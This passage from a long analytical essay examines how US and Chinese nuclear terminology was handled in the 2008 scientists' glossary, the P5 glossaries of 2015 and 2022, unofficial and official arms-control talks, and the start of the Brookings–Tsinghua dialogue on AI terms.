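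The definition also leaves open whether China could fire while enemy missiles are still in the air, which strategists call "launch on warning". In both languages the counterattack comes after China has suffered a nuclear attack, which seems to rule that out. But the glossary lists "launch on warning" only as a pair of equivalent terms, with no comment on whether it is compatible with no first use. An American might say that a country whose missiles explode first has used nuclear weapons first, even if it was reacting to an attack. A Chinese official could reply that the enemy used them first by launching. The question was mostly hypothetical in 2008, but it has become more important as China has been improving its early warning and rapid response.

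The scientists also did not define "nuclear threat" or "nuclear blackmail", although China's strategy aims to prevent threats as well as attacks. If an American president sends bombers to the region during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials may regard this as a nuclear threat, while the Americans call it reassurance for their allies. To write a shared definition, the two teams would have had to decide whether such cases count as threats, and they might never have agreed.

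### Political terms and the assassin's mace

"Hegemonism" (*baquan zhuyi*) is a standard Chinese charge against powerful countries that impose their will on others. The glossary gives only the translation, so an American reader would not learn from it that Chinese officials often direct the word at the United States. "New international political order" and "comprehensive national power" are also translated without explanation. Chinese diplomats use all of these terms regularly, and many probably came from the Chinese team's first list.

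The glossary's English and Chinese versions define the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence differently, though the phrase is central to Chinese diplomacy. Both give a full definition of the principles, which China and India adopted in 1954, and end by noting that many international documents have since adopted them. Only the Chinese version adds that they have become generally recognised norms of international relations. The English definition is labelled "Modified from" and the Chinese one "From". It looks as if the American scientists would not accept the extra claim and the Chinese scientists kept it in the Chinese version, though the difference could also be an editing mistake.

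The glossary also contains many terms from the George W. Bush administration, including "tailored deterrence", "responsive force" and the "new strategic triad" of strike forces, defences and defence industry. It defines "hedging strategy" as cooperating with a country where possible while preparing for it to turn hostile. The Chinese translation is *liangmian xiazhu*, literally "placing bets on both sides". The scientists took the definition from a Pentagon news article about American policy towards China, although the entry does not mention China.

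One of the longest arguments was over the term "assassin's mace" (*shashoujian*). American analysts use it for a Chinese plan to defeat a stronger opponent with a sudden technological blow, especially if the United States intervenes in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese team at first refused to include the term and dismissed it as American jargon, Lu told Physics Today. They relented after learning that Jiang Zemin, China's former president, had used it in a speech.

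The published definition of "assassin's mace" describes a metal weapon that heroes in classical Chinese novels throw unexpectedly at an opponent, and by extension a special skill saved for a critical moment. It explains the Chinese idiom accurately but leaves out what American analysts mean by the term, even though that meaning was presumably why the Americans wanted the term in the glossary. The entry would not help a Chinese delegate who heard an American general talk about assassin's mace weapons understand why the general was concerned.

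Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley scientist who served on the American team and chaired its parent committee, called the process "enormously useful" because the Chinese discussions had shown him more of the ambiguities in translation. The argument over the mace supports his view, since the participants learned what each side meant by the term. But later delegates, who had missed that discussion, would have only the glossary entry, which describes a metal weapon.

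### The missing definition of strategic stability

The index lists "strategic stability" under "Arms Control, Disarmament and International Security", along with "hegemonism" and the Five Principles, rather than under "nuclear strategy" with deterrence. This would fit the broad Chinese sense of the term, but it may well mean nothing, because the same part of the index includes "crisis stability" and "arms race stability", which belong to the narrow sense.

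None of the three has a definition. According to the preface, this means the scientists readily agreed on a translation and saw little likelihood of misunderstanding. *Zhanlüe wendingxing* is an unobjectionable translation of "strategic stability". The glossary has no entry for "mutual vulnerability", the condition on which the narrow sense depends. Its entry for "mutual assured destruction" also gives only the English and Chinese terms, without a definition.

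The most likely explanation is that the scientists on both sides, like Li's "reductionists", already used "strategic stability" in the narrow sense and so would have seen no need to define it. The Chinese political leaders who used the term differently did not take part in the project. A committee of diplomats and international relations scholars might have noticed the problem sooner, but would probably have handled technical terms, such as those for centrifuges, less well.

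A short note could have given the narrow sense and warned that some Chinese speakers use the term for political relations as a whole. It could have helped new American officials who took the term in a Chinese speech as a sign of interest in arms control, though it would not have changed China's response to the American proposal of 2021. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the omission, since the scientists included definitions of yellowcake and the guards' hidden alarm.

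## The P5 glossary of 2015 and its 2022 edition

In 2015, seven years after the scientists' glossary, the five nuclear-weapon states published their own. All five governments approved it, unlike the 2008 book, but it left out most of the terms that American and Chinese officials misunderstand. Neither the 2015 nor the 2022 edition has an entry for deterrence, strategic stability or no first use.

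### How China came to lead the work

The glossary came out of the P5 process, a series of meetings that began with a British proposal. In February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host a conference of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on how one state can check that another has dismantled its warheads. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) traces what became of the idea, drawing on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. By the first meeting, in London in September 2009, the agenda had widened and most participants were policy officials.

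In the London statement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the P5 said they had looked at sharing definitions of nuclear terms. In Paris in 2011, they set up a working group to write a glossary. China was leading the group by June 2012, when the P5 agreed on its work plan.

Britain continued to work on verifying disarmament. In April 2012 it hosted experts from the other four and told them what it had learned from its research with Norway. France led the work on reporting, and by April 2014 the five had agreed on a common framework for the national reports they owed the treaty's other members.

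The five gave no public reason for choosing China, but it had recent experience because Chinese scientists had drawn up the first list of terms for the 2008 glossary. The National Academies say that the 2008 project led to the P5 glossary. A P5 official told Hoell and Persbo that the P5 glossary had its origin in treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. These accounts could both be true, because diplomats may have had the US–Soviet model in mind and still found the 2008 glossary useful.

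The working group met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014, and a Chinese publisher printed the glossary in April 2015. China then submitted it, on behalf of all five states, to the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years. The submission, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015), is conference document NPT/CONF.2015/41.

### What is in the first edition

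The P5 Working Group wrote every entry in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The foreword's total of 227 terms includes 40 treaties and organisations that the appendix names without defining. The other 187 have definitions. The table sorts the entries in both editions by subject.

| Subject | Entries in 2015 | Entries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic policy | 1 | 3 |
| Other arms control and weapons terms | 14 | 6 |
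| Nuclear testing | 25 | 4 |
| Production of nuclear material | 28 | 7 |
| Non-proliferation, mainly safeguards | 39 | 6 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | 16 | 12 |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 10 |
| Safety and security | 15 | 10 |
| Appendices | 62 | 2 |
| Total | 227 | 60 |

The only entry on strategic policy in the 2015 glossary is "nuclear parity". Two nations have parity when their nuclear forces are "perceived to be approximately equal" in quantity, quality and effectiveness. The definition does not specify whose perception counts, so if American officials thought China was close to parity and Chinese officials thought it was far behind, both could cite the glossary to support their view.

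The glossary does not explain *weishe*, and it omits "first strike", "second strike" and "mutual vulnerability". The chapter on non-proliferation fills more than half of the main text, and most of it concerns inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. These inspections fall mainly on states that have no nuclear weapons, so the glossary covers checks on other countries in much more detail than the five states' own forces.

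Some of the weapons definitions would matter in a treaty. The English text defines a submarine-launched ballistic missile as one "of a type, any one of which" has been in a submarine or launched from one. If a navy fires a single missile of a new type from a submarine, every missile of that type counts as submarine-launched, including any on land. The wording follows New START, the US–Russian arms treaty of 2010. China had never accepted a treaty limit on its missiles, but it endorsed a definition that American and Russian inspectors used for counting missiles.

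The Chinese and Russian definitions keep this rule, but the French one seems to lose it. It covers any missile that a submarine has carried or launched, whatever its type, which would count that individual missile but not others of the same type. The English and French definitions of "nuclear weapon" also differ. The English uses "weapon assembly", while the French uses *système d'arme*, which normally means "weapon system" and can include the missile as well as the warhead. In 2008 the scientists had recorded a disagreement on this point by printing several definitions. The governments printed only one, but a trace of the disagreement remains in the French translation.

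Other differences are only embarrassing. "Nuclear stockpile stewardship" means keeping warheads safe and effective without test explosions. The English definition applies to any country, but the French heading calls it an American programme. The English entry on spontaneous fission, the splitting of a nucleus without an outside trigger, describes the process as otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, while the Russian entry describes it as completely different.

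### Consensus and the disclaimer

The working group worked by consensus, so any of the five governments could block a term or a definition. To define deterrence, they would have needed a single text acceptable to both the United States, which regarded deterrence as the basis of its security, and China, which had long used the word for what other powers did to it. They could have listed several meanings, as the scientists did for "strategic defence", but each government would then have had to approve its rivals' explanations of their own threats.

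No public record shows which terms the delegates proposed and dropped. In April 2014 the five states promised to submit their results on the terms "currently under discussion" and described this as a first phase, so they may have been leaving the harder terms for later.

The need for consensus probably also explains why some of the definitions are so broad. The glossary defines nuclear arms reduction as a decrease in a state's deployed "and/or" non-deployed, strategic "and/or" non-strategic warheads "and/or" launchers and delivery vehicles. A government could scrap some old launchers, build more warheads, and still have carried out a reduction. Nuclear disarmament includes the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons, any measure that contributes to it, and the final state without them, so each of the five states could claim to be disarming already.

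The definition of nuclear arms control is stricter, requiring limits or restraints that states have "mutually agreed". China's no-first-use pledge would not qualify, even if it reduces the danger of war, because China made it alone.

The five also agreed on a disclaimer, which they repeated almost word for word in the second edition. The glossary has no legal status and does not change the meaning of any term in international agreements or commitments or in national laws. Its terms may mean something else in other contexts. The definitions do not commit any country, legally or politically, to a position in discussions of present or future agreements.

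Government lawyers had good reason to want the disclaimer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", for example, and without the disclaimer another member might have used the glossary's definition to argue about what the treaty forbids. But the disclaimer also means that an American negotiator could not hold China to the rule for counting missiles. Negotiators could start from that definition, and China could ask for a different one.

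The five governments published no definition of deterrence, even though a nonbinding text should be easier to agree on. Fear of a legal obligation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may have run out of time, or they may not have wanted to explain their threats in a document meant to reassure countries without nuclear weapons.

### The second edition

In September 2016 the five decided to do more work on the glossary, but their relations were getting worse and they held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018. China again led the second phase, which began after the five met in Beijing in January 2019. The working group met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and finished the text in 2021.

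The pandemic had delayed the review conference, originally planned for April 2020. China submitted the P5 Working Group's new edition of the glossary on behalf of all five states on 31 December 2021, four days before the conference was supposed to open. The organisers then postponed the conference again, to August 2022.

The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022) has seven chapters. Six cover the same subjects as in the 2015 edition: arms control and disarmament, nuclear testing, production of nuclear material, non-proliferation, nuclear energy, and safety and security. The seventh, on verification, monitoring and inspection, is new as a separate chapter.

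The "2022 edition" is a supplement to the 2015 glossary. Its index lists 60 entries, and none repeats a heading from 2015. The English foreword mentions "60 new terms", which could mean 60 additions to the original 227, and the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total. Both are right. Readers still need the 2015 glossary for the definitions of "nuclear weapon" and "nuclear disarmament". Together the two books have 287 entries, of which four are about strategic policy.

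The first of the three new strategic policy terms is "de-target", which means reducing risk by not aiming missiles at any state's national territory in peacetime. The definition does not cover ships at sea or apply once a war has begun. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised in 1998 not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. Such a promise could limit the damage from an accidental launch, but another government cannot easily verify it, and crews can quickly restore the old targets.

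"Nuclear declaratory policy" is policy on nuclear forces that a government announces in public statements and documents. The entry gives no examples, but China's no-first-use pledge would be one. American strategists often use the term to contrast what a government announces with what its forces are ready to do, but the definition omits this contrast. Sceptics who doubt China's pledge are pointing to a possible gap between the two. The Russian text refers to policy on the *use* of nuclear forces, so an announcement about the size of an arsenal would fit the English definition but perhaps not the Russian one.

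The third term is "positive security assurances", which are promises to help non-nuclear countries. "Negative" assurances are promises not to use nuclear weapons against such countries. The five reaffirmed both kinds in their 2016 joint statement, but neither edition of the glossary defines the negative kind. A common definition would have been harder to write because China gives this promise without conditions and the others attach exceptions, whereas helping the victim of a nuclear attack is much less controversial.

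The new chapter on verification is more substantial. The 2015 section of the same name mostly covered International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. The 2022 chapter adds 12 terms, including several from arms control between nuclear powers. Elsewhere, the new edition defines warhead dismantlement as taking the warhead apart, including separating the explosives from the nuclear material. Browne had wanted the laboratories to discuss this subject in 2008.

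One of the chapter's 12 terms is "information barrier". For example, inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the owner does not want them to learn how the warhead works. A detector measures the radiation, and a barrier between the detector and the inspectors lets through only a "yes" or "no". The definition allows for equipment, administrative procedures or both, as long as they hide secrets unrelated to the inspection and permit the necessary measurement. Chinese and American engineers could use this entry to start designing such a system, although their governments had no treaty that required one.

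The 2022 edition also adds four security terms, including one for the unauthorised removal of nuclear material, to the chapter on "nuclear safety and security". In 2015 all 15 terms in that chapter concerned radiation, contamination or disasters.

Another addition relates to American complaints about Chinese secrecy. The first edition defined transparency as a state's voluntary disclosure of information about its security policies, on the principle of "undiminished security for all". A government that kept its warhead numbers secret could therefore argue that publishing them would diminish its security. The 2022 entry on a "transparency measure" covers voluntary "or agreed" rules that provide information on plans, activities or capabilities. The entry does not oblige China to disclose anything, but it describes the kind of disclosure the United States had been asking for.

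### Reception

Some non-nuclear states were disappointed by the first edition. Hoell and Persbo report that it "borrowed" many definitions from bilateral glossaries and from those of the international agencies for safeguards and the nuclear test ban, and that it lacked vocabulary for disarmament. Critics accused the five of being unwilling to make progress. One called the work an insult on top of an injury, because some of the five were then questioning disarmament promises they had made at the 2000 and 2010 review conferences. An earlier report had warned that people might see the glossary as lightweight or as a distraction from "real" disarmament.

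P5 officials replied that disarmament depends on the technical work of narrowing gaps between interpretations. One said the five had reaffirmed the earlier work by adopting existing definitions. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about borrowing. Russia and the United States already shared the New START definitions, but China, Britain and France were not parties to that treaty. A new definition would only have given inspectors a second rule to reconcile with the first.

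The 2022 edition addresses the complaint about disarmament less well. The first edition did define disarmament and arms reduction, but so loosely that the definitions implied no obligations. Neither edition has an entry for "irreversibility", the principle that states should not be able to rebuild what they have dismantled, which the five accepted in 2000. The verification terms in the 2022 edition partly address the criticism, whether or not the five intended them to.

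The other defence of the glossary is that writing it brought the right people together. Both forewords refer to regular exchanges among the five countries' experts and describe greater mutual understanding as a purpose of the process. The working group met seven times, and few other subjects brought Chinese, American and Russian officials together so often. An official told Hoell and Persbo that, given the state of relations, continuing the P5 conversation was itself "a tremendous achievement".

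The scientists of 2008 described some of their arguments afterwards, including the one about the assassin's mace, but nobody has published a comparable account of the P5 talks. It is therefore hard to say what the P5 participants learned. The contacts also depended on politics more than their defenders might wish, since more than two years passed between the decision to continue and the start of the second phase. If the delegates discussed deterrence and could not agree, they may have understood each other better afterwards, but officials who did not attend have only an entry on nuclear parity to consult.

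### Why China may have wanted the role

The closest thing to direct evidence concerns the second phase. According to Hoell and Persbo, China was intent on producing a long document to show how much progress the five had made since 2015. Officials from other P5 states thought this unrealistic, and one complained about trying to do in months what they had expected to take several years. The finished document had 60 entries and was about a quarter as long as the first.

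A desire for prestige fits this evidence, since the glossary let China coordinate a project in which the United States and Russia, with far larger arsenals and decades of experience in arms control, were ordinary members. More recent Chinese statements help explain why that would appeal to Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the country "an important and constructive force" in international arms control in 2026. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the Chinese view that the P5 share responsibility for the nuclear order and should avoid mutual recrimination. Neither source discusses the glossary, so they are evidence only of a general attitude.

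The role also required little disclosure from China. At the 2010 review conference, the treaty's members agreed on an action plan. Action 5 called on the nuclear-weapon states to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence", and both forewords present the glossary as an important step in carrying this out. China could therefore get credit for transparency by defining words, without publishing its number of warheads or letting anyone inspect them. Leading the work on reporting or verification would have drawn more attention to what China kept secret. China still took part in reporting, since all five states introduced national reports in 2014.

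A more suspicious explanation is that China wanted to control which terms went in, but there is no evidence that it used its leadership of the group to exclude "deterrence", and under the consensus rule it could have done so without leading. The other four states had their own sensitivities. For instance, an entry on no first use would have invited non-nuclear states to ask why only China had made an unconditional pledge.

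The 2015 foreword credits "the leadership of the People's Republic of China". The 2022 foreword covers the same years but describes China's role more modestly, as "coordinating the joint efforts" of all five states. The other governments may have become less comfortable with China's prominence.

### No announced third phase

In 2015 the P5 wrote that they intended to revise and update the glossary. In 2022 they promised only to continue discussing the "topics and issues" in it, which does not require another edition. At their London conference in February 2020, they had decided to keep discussing nuclear doctrines after the review conference, but they made no similar decision about the glossary.

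The agenda has since shifted to doctrines. When China chaired the process again, it convened experts from the five in Dubai in December 2024 to discuss them. Britain took over in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year. Its report to the 2026 review conference listed the subjects as doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical ways to reduce that risk. The statements from 2024 to 2026 collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies do not mention the glossary. Experts could have kept working on it without an announcement, but there is no sign that the five had agreed on a third phase when the review conference opened in April 2026.

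## What followed the glossaries in nuclear talks

American and Chinese experts understand each other's nuclear terms much better than they did in 2004, when their main unofficial dialogue began. But there is little public evidence that either glossary caused the improvement, and official talks that might have used a shared vocabulary have been rare and short.

### Traces of use

The National Academies planned to review the impact of the 2008 glossary project a year after publication and to hold further discussions of how each country uses the key terms in policy. They later reported that the follow-up had included "reviews of impact" and the addition of a few terms. Their summary gives no findings, so it is unclear how many people outside the two committees used the book.

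If the Academies are right that the 2008 book led to the P5 glossary, its most visible effect was another glossary.

Records of use in talks are even scarcer. An interpreter who looked up a term and got it right would probably leave no record of doing so, so the lack of accounts from interpreters proves little. But no negotiator seems to have described a dispute that an entry in either glossary settled, and some of the experts best placed to mention the 2008 glossary don't. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020) reviews the Track 1.5 dialogue, in which Santoro and Gromoll both took part, and discusses "deterrence" and "strategic stability" at length without referring to the glossary. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects assessments from two American and two Chinese participants. One of them, the retired general Yao Yunzhu, mentions the scientists' dialogue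 that produced the glossary but not the glossary itself.

The scientists may still have brought their work into these meetings themselves. Hu Side, who had guided the Chinese glossary team, briefed the Track 1.5 group on China's nuclear modernisation, and Yao considers his presentation one of the two most memorable.

The National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms* describes an ongoing project by the same two groups, modelled on the 2008 book. This time they plan to consult government and industry as well as academics, and to choose terms for their importance in international discussions. If they do, they should be less likely to leave a term as troublesome as "strategic stability" undefined.

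### Years of explaining terms

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the Track 1.5 participants needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts. Early on, Chinese participants looked alarmed when Americans talked about wanting to "strengthen deterrence", because "deterrence" suggested blackmail to them. They also wondered whether "strategic stability" meant preventing China's rise. By this estimate, the participants overcame the worst of these difficulties at about the time the glossary appeared.

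According to Yao, the talks still included "specific and intensive discussions of terminology" after 2009. Her examples include deterrence, extended deterrence and strategic stability, of which the glossary had defined only the first two. She thinks the talks eventually made possible "a substantially new and better form of communication". Roberts likewise counts a shared vocabulary among the talks' achievements.

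The talks also showed that the two sides defined "parity" differently. American officials worried for years about a Chinese "sprint to parity", meaning a rush to match the American arsenal, and Chinese experts assured them that China did not want parity. But according to Roberts, the Chinese side also pointed out that the PLA's official dictionary defines parity as a condition of mutual vulnerability, regardless of numbers. China very much wanted parity in that sense. The P5 glossary's entry on nuclear parity does not include this definition.

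One of the most alarming misunderstandings that Santoro and Gromoll describe arose because Chinese participants misjudged what the United States would do, not because of terminology. They suggested that destroying American satellites would calm a conflict, because American forces depend on satellites and Washington would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack could even warrant a nuclear response, which the Chinese participants found hard to believe.

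It is impossible to isolate the effect of a glossary from this record. The scientists published theirs in the middle of a series of 22 Track 1.5 meetings, and at least one of them took part in both projects. No comparable group of experts had only the meetings or only the glossary. The improvement in understanding might have happened without the glossary. The glossary may also have helped in ways that worsening political relations hid.

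### Official talks and why they stopped

The table lists the main talks, refusals and breaks since 2008.

| Date | What happened | Reason given for stopping or refusing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | The two defence ministries held an experts' meeting on nuclear issues at the Pentagon | China postponed the next meeting over an American arms sale to Taiwan |
| 2009–2017 | Track 1.5 meetings flourished, and Washington repeatedly proposed official talks | China said conditions were not "ripe" |
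| 2018 | China postponed that year's Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing | American sanctions on a PLA department and its head |
| 2019–2020 | The American sponsor ended the Track 1.5 dialogue | Missed meetings, fewer senior Chinese participants and no official talks |
| July 2020 | China refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia | The gap between its arsenal and theirs |
| November 2023 | The two governments held an official arms control meeting in Washington | None at the time |
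| July 2024 | China suspended the official talks | American arms sales to Taiwan |
| November 2026 | The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks | – |

The 2008 meeting came after a long wait. According to China-US Focus, President George W. Bush had personally proposed to Hu Jintao that the commander of China's missile force visit the United States. The meeting took place in the month given in the Chinese glossary's imprint, and it was the only one of its kind. The November 2023 arms control meeting was not followed by another either, according to the Arms Control Association. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the two countries have almost no tradition of bilateral negotiation on strategic issues.

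None of the reasons in the table concerns wording. The American sponsor, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had spent about $5 million on the Track 1.5 dialogue over 15 years, partly in the hope that it would lead to official talks. Instead, Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. The Americans had threatened to stop, and Roberts writes that some in Washington felt they had to carry out the threat. Chinese participants also had complaints, including trouble getting visas and harassment at American airports.

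Wording came up in arguments over why official talks never started. Chinese participants told the Americans that they had not fully understood what President Barack Obama wanted to discuss when he invited China to talks on strategic nuclear weapons. Some later blamed China's refusal on his administration's failure to define "strategic stability" precisely.

In 2010 Washington offered China an official briefing on its new Nuclear Posture Review, and Beijing declined. A definition would have been useful but probably would not have changed that answer, since a government that was mainly confused about American intentions would have had good reason to accept. Chinese participants also said they expected the Americans to use official talks to press for more information about China's forces. According to Roberts, the Communist Party rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its experts to accept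 the American invitation.

Those experts had largely agreed among themselves on what the term meant. In Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017), Chinese participants said that strategic specialists in their country understood it much as Americans did. They warned that if the next American nuclear review left the term out, China would wonder about Washington's intentions. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Trump administration soon dropped the concept, just as Chinese participants were warming to the American interpretation.

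By autumn 2026 the two governments were quietly talking again. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that P5 officials discussed nuclear doctrines in New York in October, and that American officials had also been talking privately to China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test. Unofficial meetings also continued. *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, covers a Pacific Forum Track II dialogue in which the two sides still had different priorities. In November NTI, an American non-profit, reported on talks its delegation had held in Beijing about preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Santoro, in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, argues that unofficial meetings should work towards official talks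 and then support them, which the earlier series failed to do.

China's conditions for arms control may be changing. On the morning of the three presidents' meeting, Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi Jinping's statement that day omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Neither remark is binding, but if China's position has changed, the bargaining seems to be about numbers, and there is no sign that a clearer definition caused the change.

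### No first use

American and Chinese participants argued about China's "no first use" pledge for 15 years, even though the term is easy to translate and the Americans knew what China had promised.

Part of the argument was about what the pledge covers. Some Chinese participants told Santoro and Gromoll's group that the pledge could not hold if precise conventional weapons were destroying China's nuclear missiles. China would plainly break the pledge if it responded with a nuclear weapon, but if it waited, it might have no nuclear missiles left. Others asked whether the pledge applied to Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. The official wording, "at any time and under any circumstances", seems to rule out both exceptions. A glossary note could point out these questions, but only the Chinese government could answer them authoritatively.

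Chinese leaders had considered the problem of conventional attack. Roberts writes that in 2008 the American side learned of a high-level review of whether to keep the pledge, abandon it or attach conditions. The leaders kept it and decided to deal with any loss of credibility by improving the quality of China's forces first, since a large increase in numbers would have contradicted their talk of a "peaceful rise". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the growth of the arsenal since then.

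The two sides also disagreed about whether the pledge was credible. Americans called it an unverifiable political statement and gave it little weight. Yao reports that the American team eventually stopped challenging its authenticity but still doubted that it would survive extreme circumstances. In 2020 Chinese officials and experts told Hoell and Persbo that Western critics were wrong to call the pledge unverifiable, because China had no launch-on-warning posture. This is reasonable evidence, since other governments can observe some of the preparations for launching on warning. But the US government already believed that China was moving towards such a posture, and such a move would make the pledge less credible by the Chinese side's own standard.

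Definitions could have helped with one part of the dispute. Some Chinese participants concluded that because the United States refused to promise no first use, it must have a policy of first use. The Americans replied many times that their doctrine allowed first use without requiring it. Yao lists this among the points on which the two sides reached consensus, but she adds that the United States would use nuclear weapons "only as a last resort". Santoro and Gromoll write that American policy was not a "last resort" policy either, so even after 15 years of talks, experienced participants described the American position differently.

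Most of the disagreement was about policy. American delegates said that a no-first-use pledge would alarm Japan and South Korea and might lead them to build their own nuclear weapons. Santoro and Gromoll find the Chinese reasoning "muddled". They argue that China would not need a retaliatory force if it could trust an American pledge, and that the pledge would be worth little if it could not. They suspect that China really wanted to weaken American alliances. That may be part of it, but a pledge can be useful without being fully reliable. It would make first use harder to justify politically, and it might affect which weapons the United States bought and how it planned to use them.

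In 2024 China proposed making the promise mutual, calling on the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a treaty pledging not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, or at least to issue a joint political statement. China and Russia had exchanged such a promise in 1994. The United States did not take up the proposal. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it had rejected a no-first-use policy as too risky because competitors were acquiring non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

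To write a useful treaty, negotiators would have to settle whether a conventional attack on nuclear missiles releases the victim from its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and whether the treaty covers Taiwan. The two sides have left both questions open. The treaty would also need terms that inspectors can check, since they cannot observe intentions. They could, for example, confirm that a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China long did.

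### Definitions in treaties

American and Soviet negotiators learned in the 1970s how much trouble an undefined word can cause. In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, the two countries promised not to convert launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The distinction mattered because a heavy missile could carry more or bigger warheads, and so threaten more of the other side's silos.

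The American delegation therefore announced that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition, and soon began replacing its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which was considerably larger and could carry six warheads. Many Americans felt cheated, but the Soviet Union had not broken the agreement, because it had never agreed to the American definition.

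The START I treaty of 1991 defined a heavy missile much more precisely, as one of a type with a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them. Each side could deploy no more than 154 heavy missiles of existing types, and the treaty banned producing, testing or deploying new types. If a country declared a new missile with a launch weight of 100,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 4,200 kilograms, the missile would count as light. If test flights then showed a throw-weight of 4,500 kilograms, it would be a new type of heavy missile, and the country would be breaking the treaty.

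The definitions were a binding part of the treaty, and each side could check whether the other was following them. The two governments exchanged technical data on every type of missile, along with radio measurements from test flights, which engineers could use to work out a missile's performance. Inspectors visited bases and measured missiles, and a joint commission dealt with disputes. No court could punish a violation, but each country could detect one and respond by halting its own reductions or leaving the treaty. A glossary provides for none of these measures, so a government that ignores one of its definitions risks at most some embarrassment.

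The new definition also required a concession. The figure of 4,350 kilograms was the SS-19's declared throw-weight, so the treaty classed the missile that had caused the original dispute as light. The Americans had already conceded this point in the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979, and they could do so because they were getting limits on Soviet forces in return. People writing a glossary have nothing similar to trade, which may be one reason why they leave the most contentious terms alone.

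The P5 glossary took its rule for counting submarine-launched missiles from New START, but not the inspections that went with it. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House notes, so no treaty now applies the rule to American and Russian missiles.

Old treaty definitions may not suit China. Li Bin, in his chapter of Roberts's collection, writes that the New START counting rule cannot apply to China's nuclear force. One likely reason is that New START counted only the warheads mounted on deployed missiles, so a country with 300 warheads in storage could have declared none. American officials gave no details when reporters asked them in 2020 what rules they would propose instead.

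China might eventually accept some inspections. In the later Track 1.5 meetings, several Chinese participants suggested that "structured verification" under a narrow agreement would be easier for Beijing to accept than general demands for openness. They also proposed that Chinese representatives observe mock inspections and US–Russian arms control negotiations.

The current dispute over nuclear testing is about evidence, since the parties agree on the rule. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with the force of ten tons of TNT, less than a thousandth that of the Hiroshima bomb. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, acknowledged in October 2026 that all five nuclear-weapon states had agreed during the test ban negotiations that the treaty prohibits even very small nuclear explosions. But he argued that the treaty's monitoring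 system cannot verify compliance with such a strict rule. CNN reported that month that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal.

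## The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries of AI terms

Artificial intelligence has no equivalent of the P5 glossary, but American and Chinese experts have been comparing AI terms for several years in an unofficial (Track II) dialogue. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run it since October 2019. Brookings calls it a dialogue on AI and "national security", while CISS calls it one on AI and "international security". The two teams published parallel glossaries, in which each side defines much the same terms in its own way, rather than trying to agree on a single text as the scientists did in 2008.

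### How the dialogue came to write two lists

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described the origins of the talks at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In July 2019, Tsinghua held a session on AI at its annual World Peace Forum. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the teams first met that October.

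Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said at the same event that he had been worried about an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had convinced many people that AI was improving very fast, and the two governments were hardly discussing AI. He also thought nuclear non-proliferation norms had emerged between two countries before spreading to others, and hoped AI norms might do the same.

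The teams met in neutral countries and published nothing for the first few years. They began by exchanging memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole considers some of their most useful work. A military has an excuse to skimp on its own safeguards if it thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers, and the memos made that harder to believe.

Participants soon noticed that they had no shared definitions. Xiao said the P5 glossary encouraged the Chinese team because it showed that even nuclear powers could agree on sensitive terms after ten years of difficult discussions. Tsinghua CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), describes a fairly ambitious initial plan for a "comprehensive" manual of terms and concepts. The Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 had reached "joint interpretation",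 which could mean that the two sides had agreed on a definition or only that they had discussed the term together.

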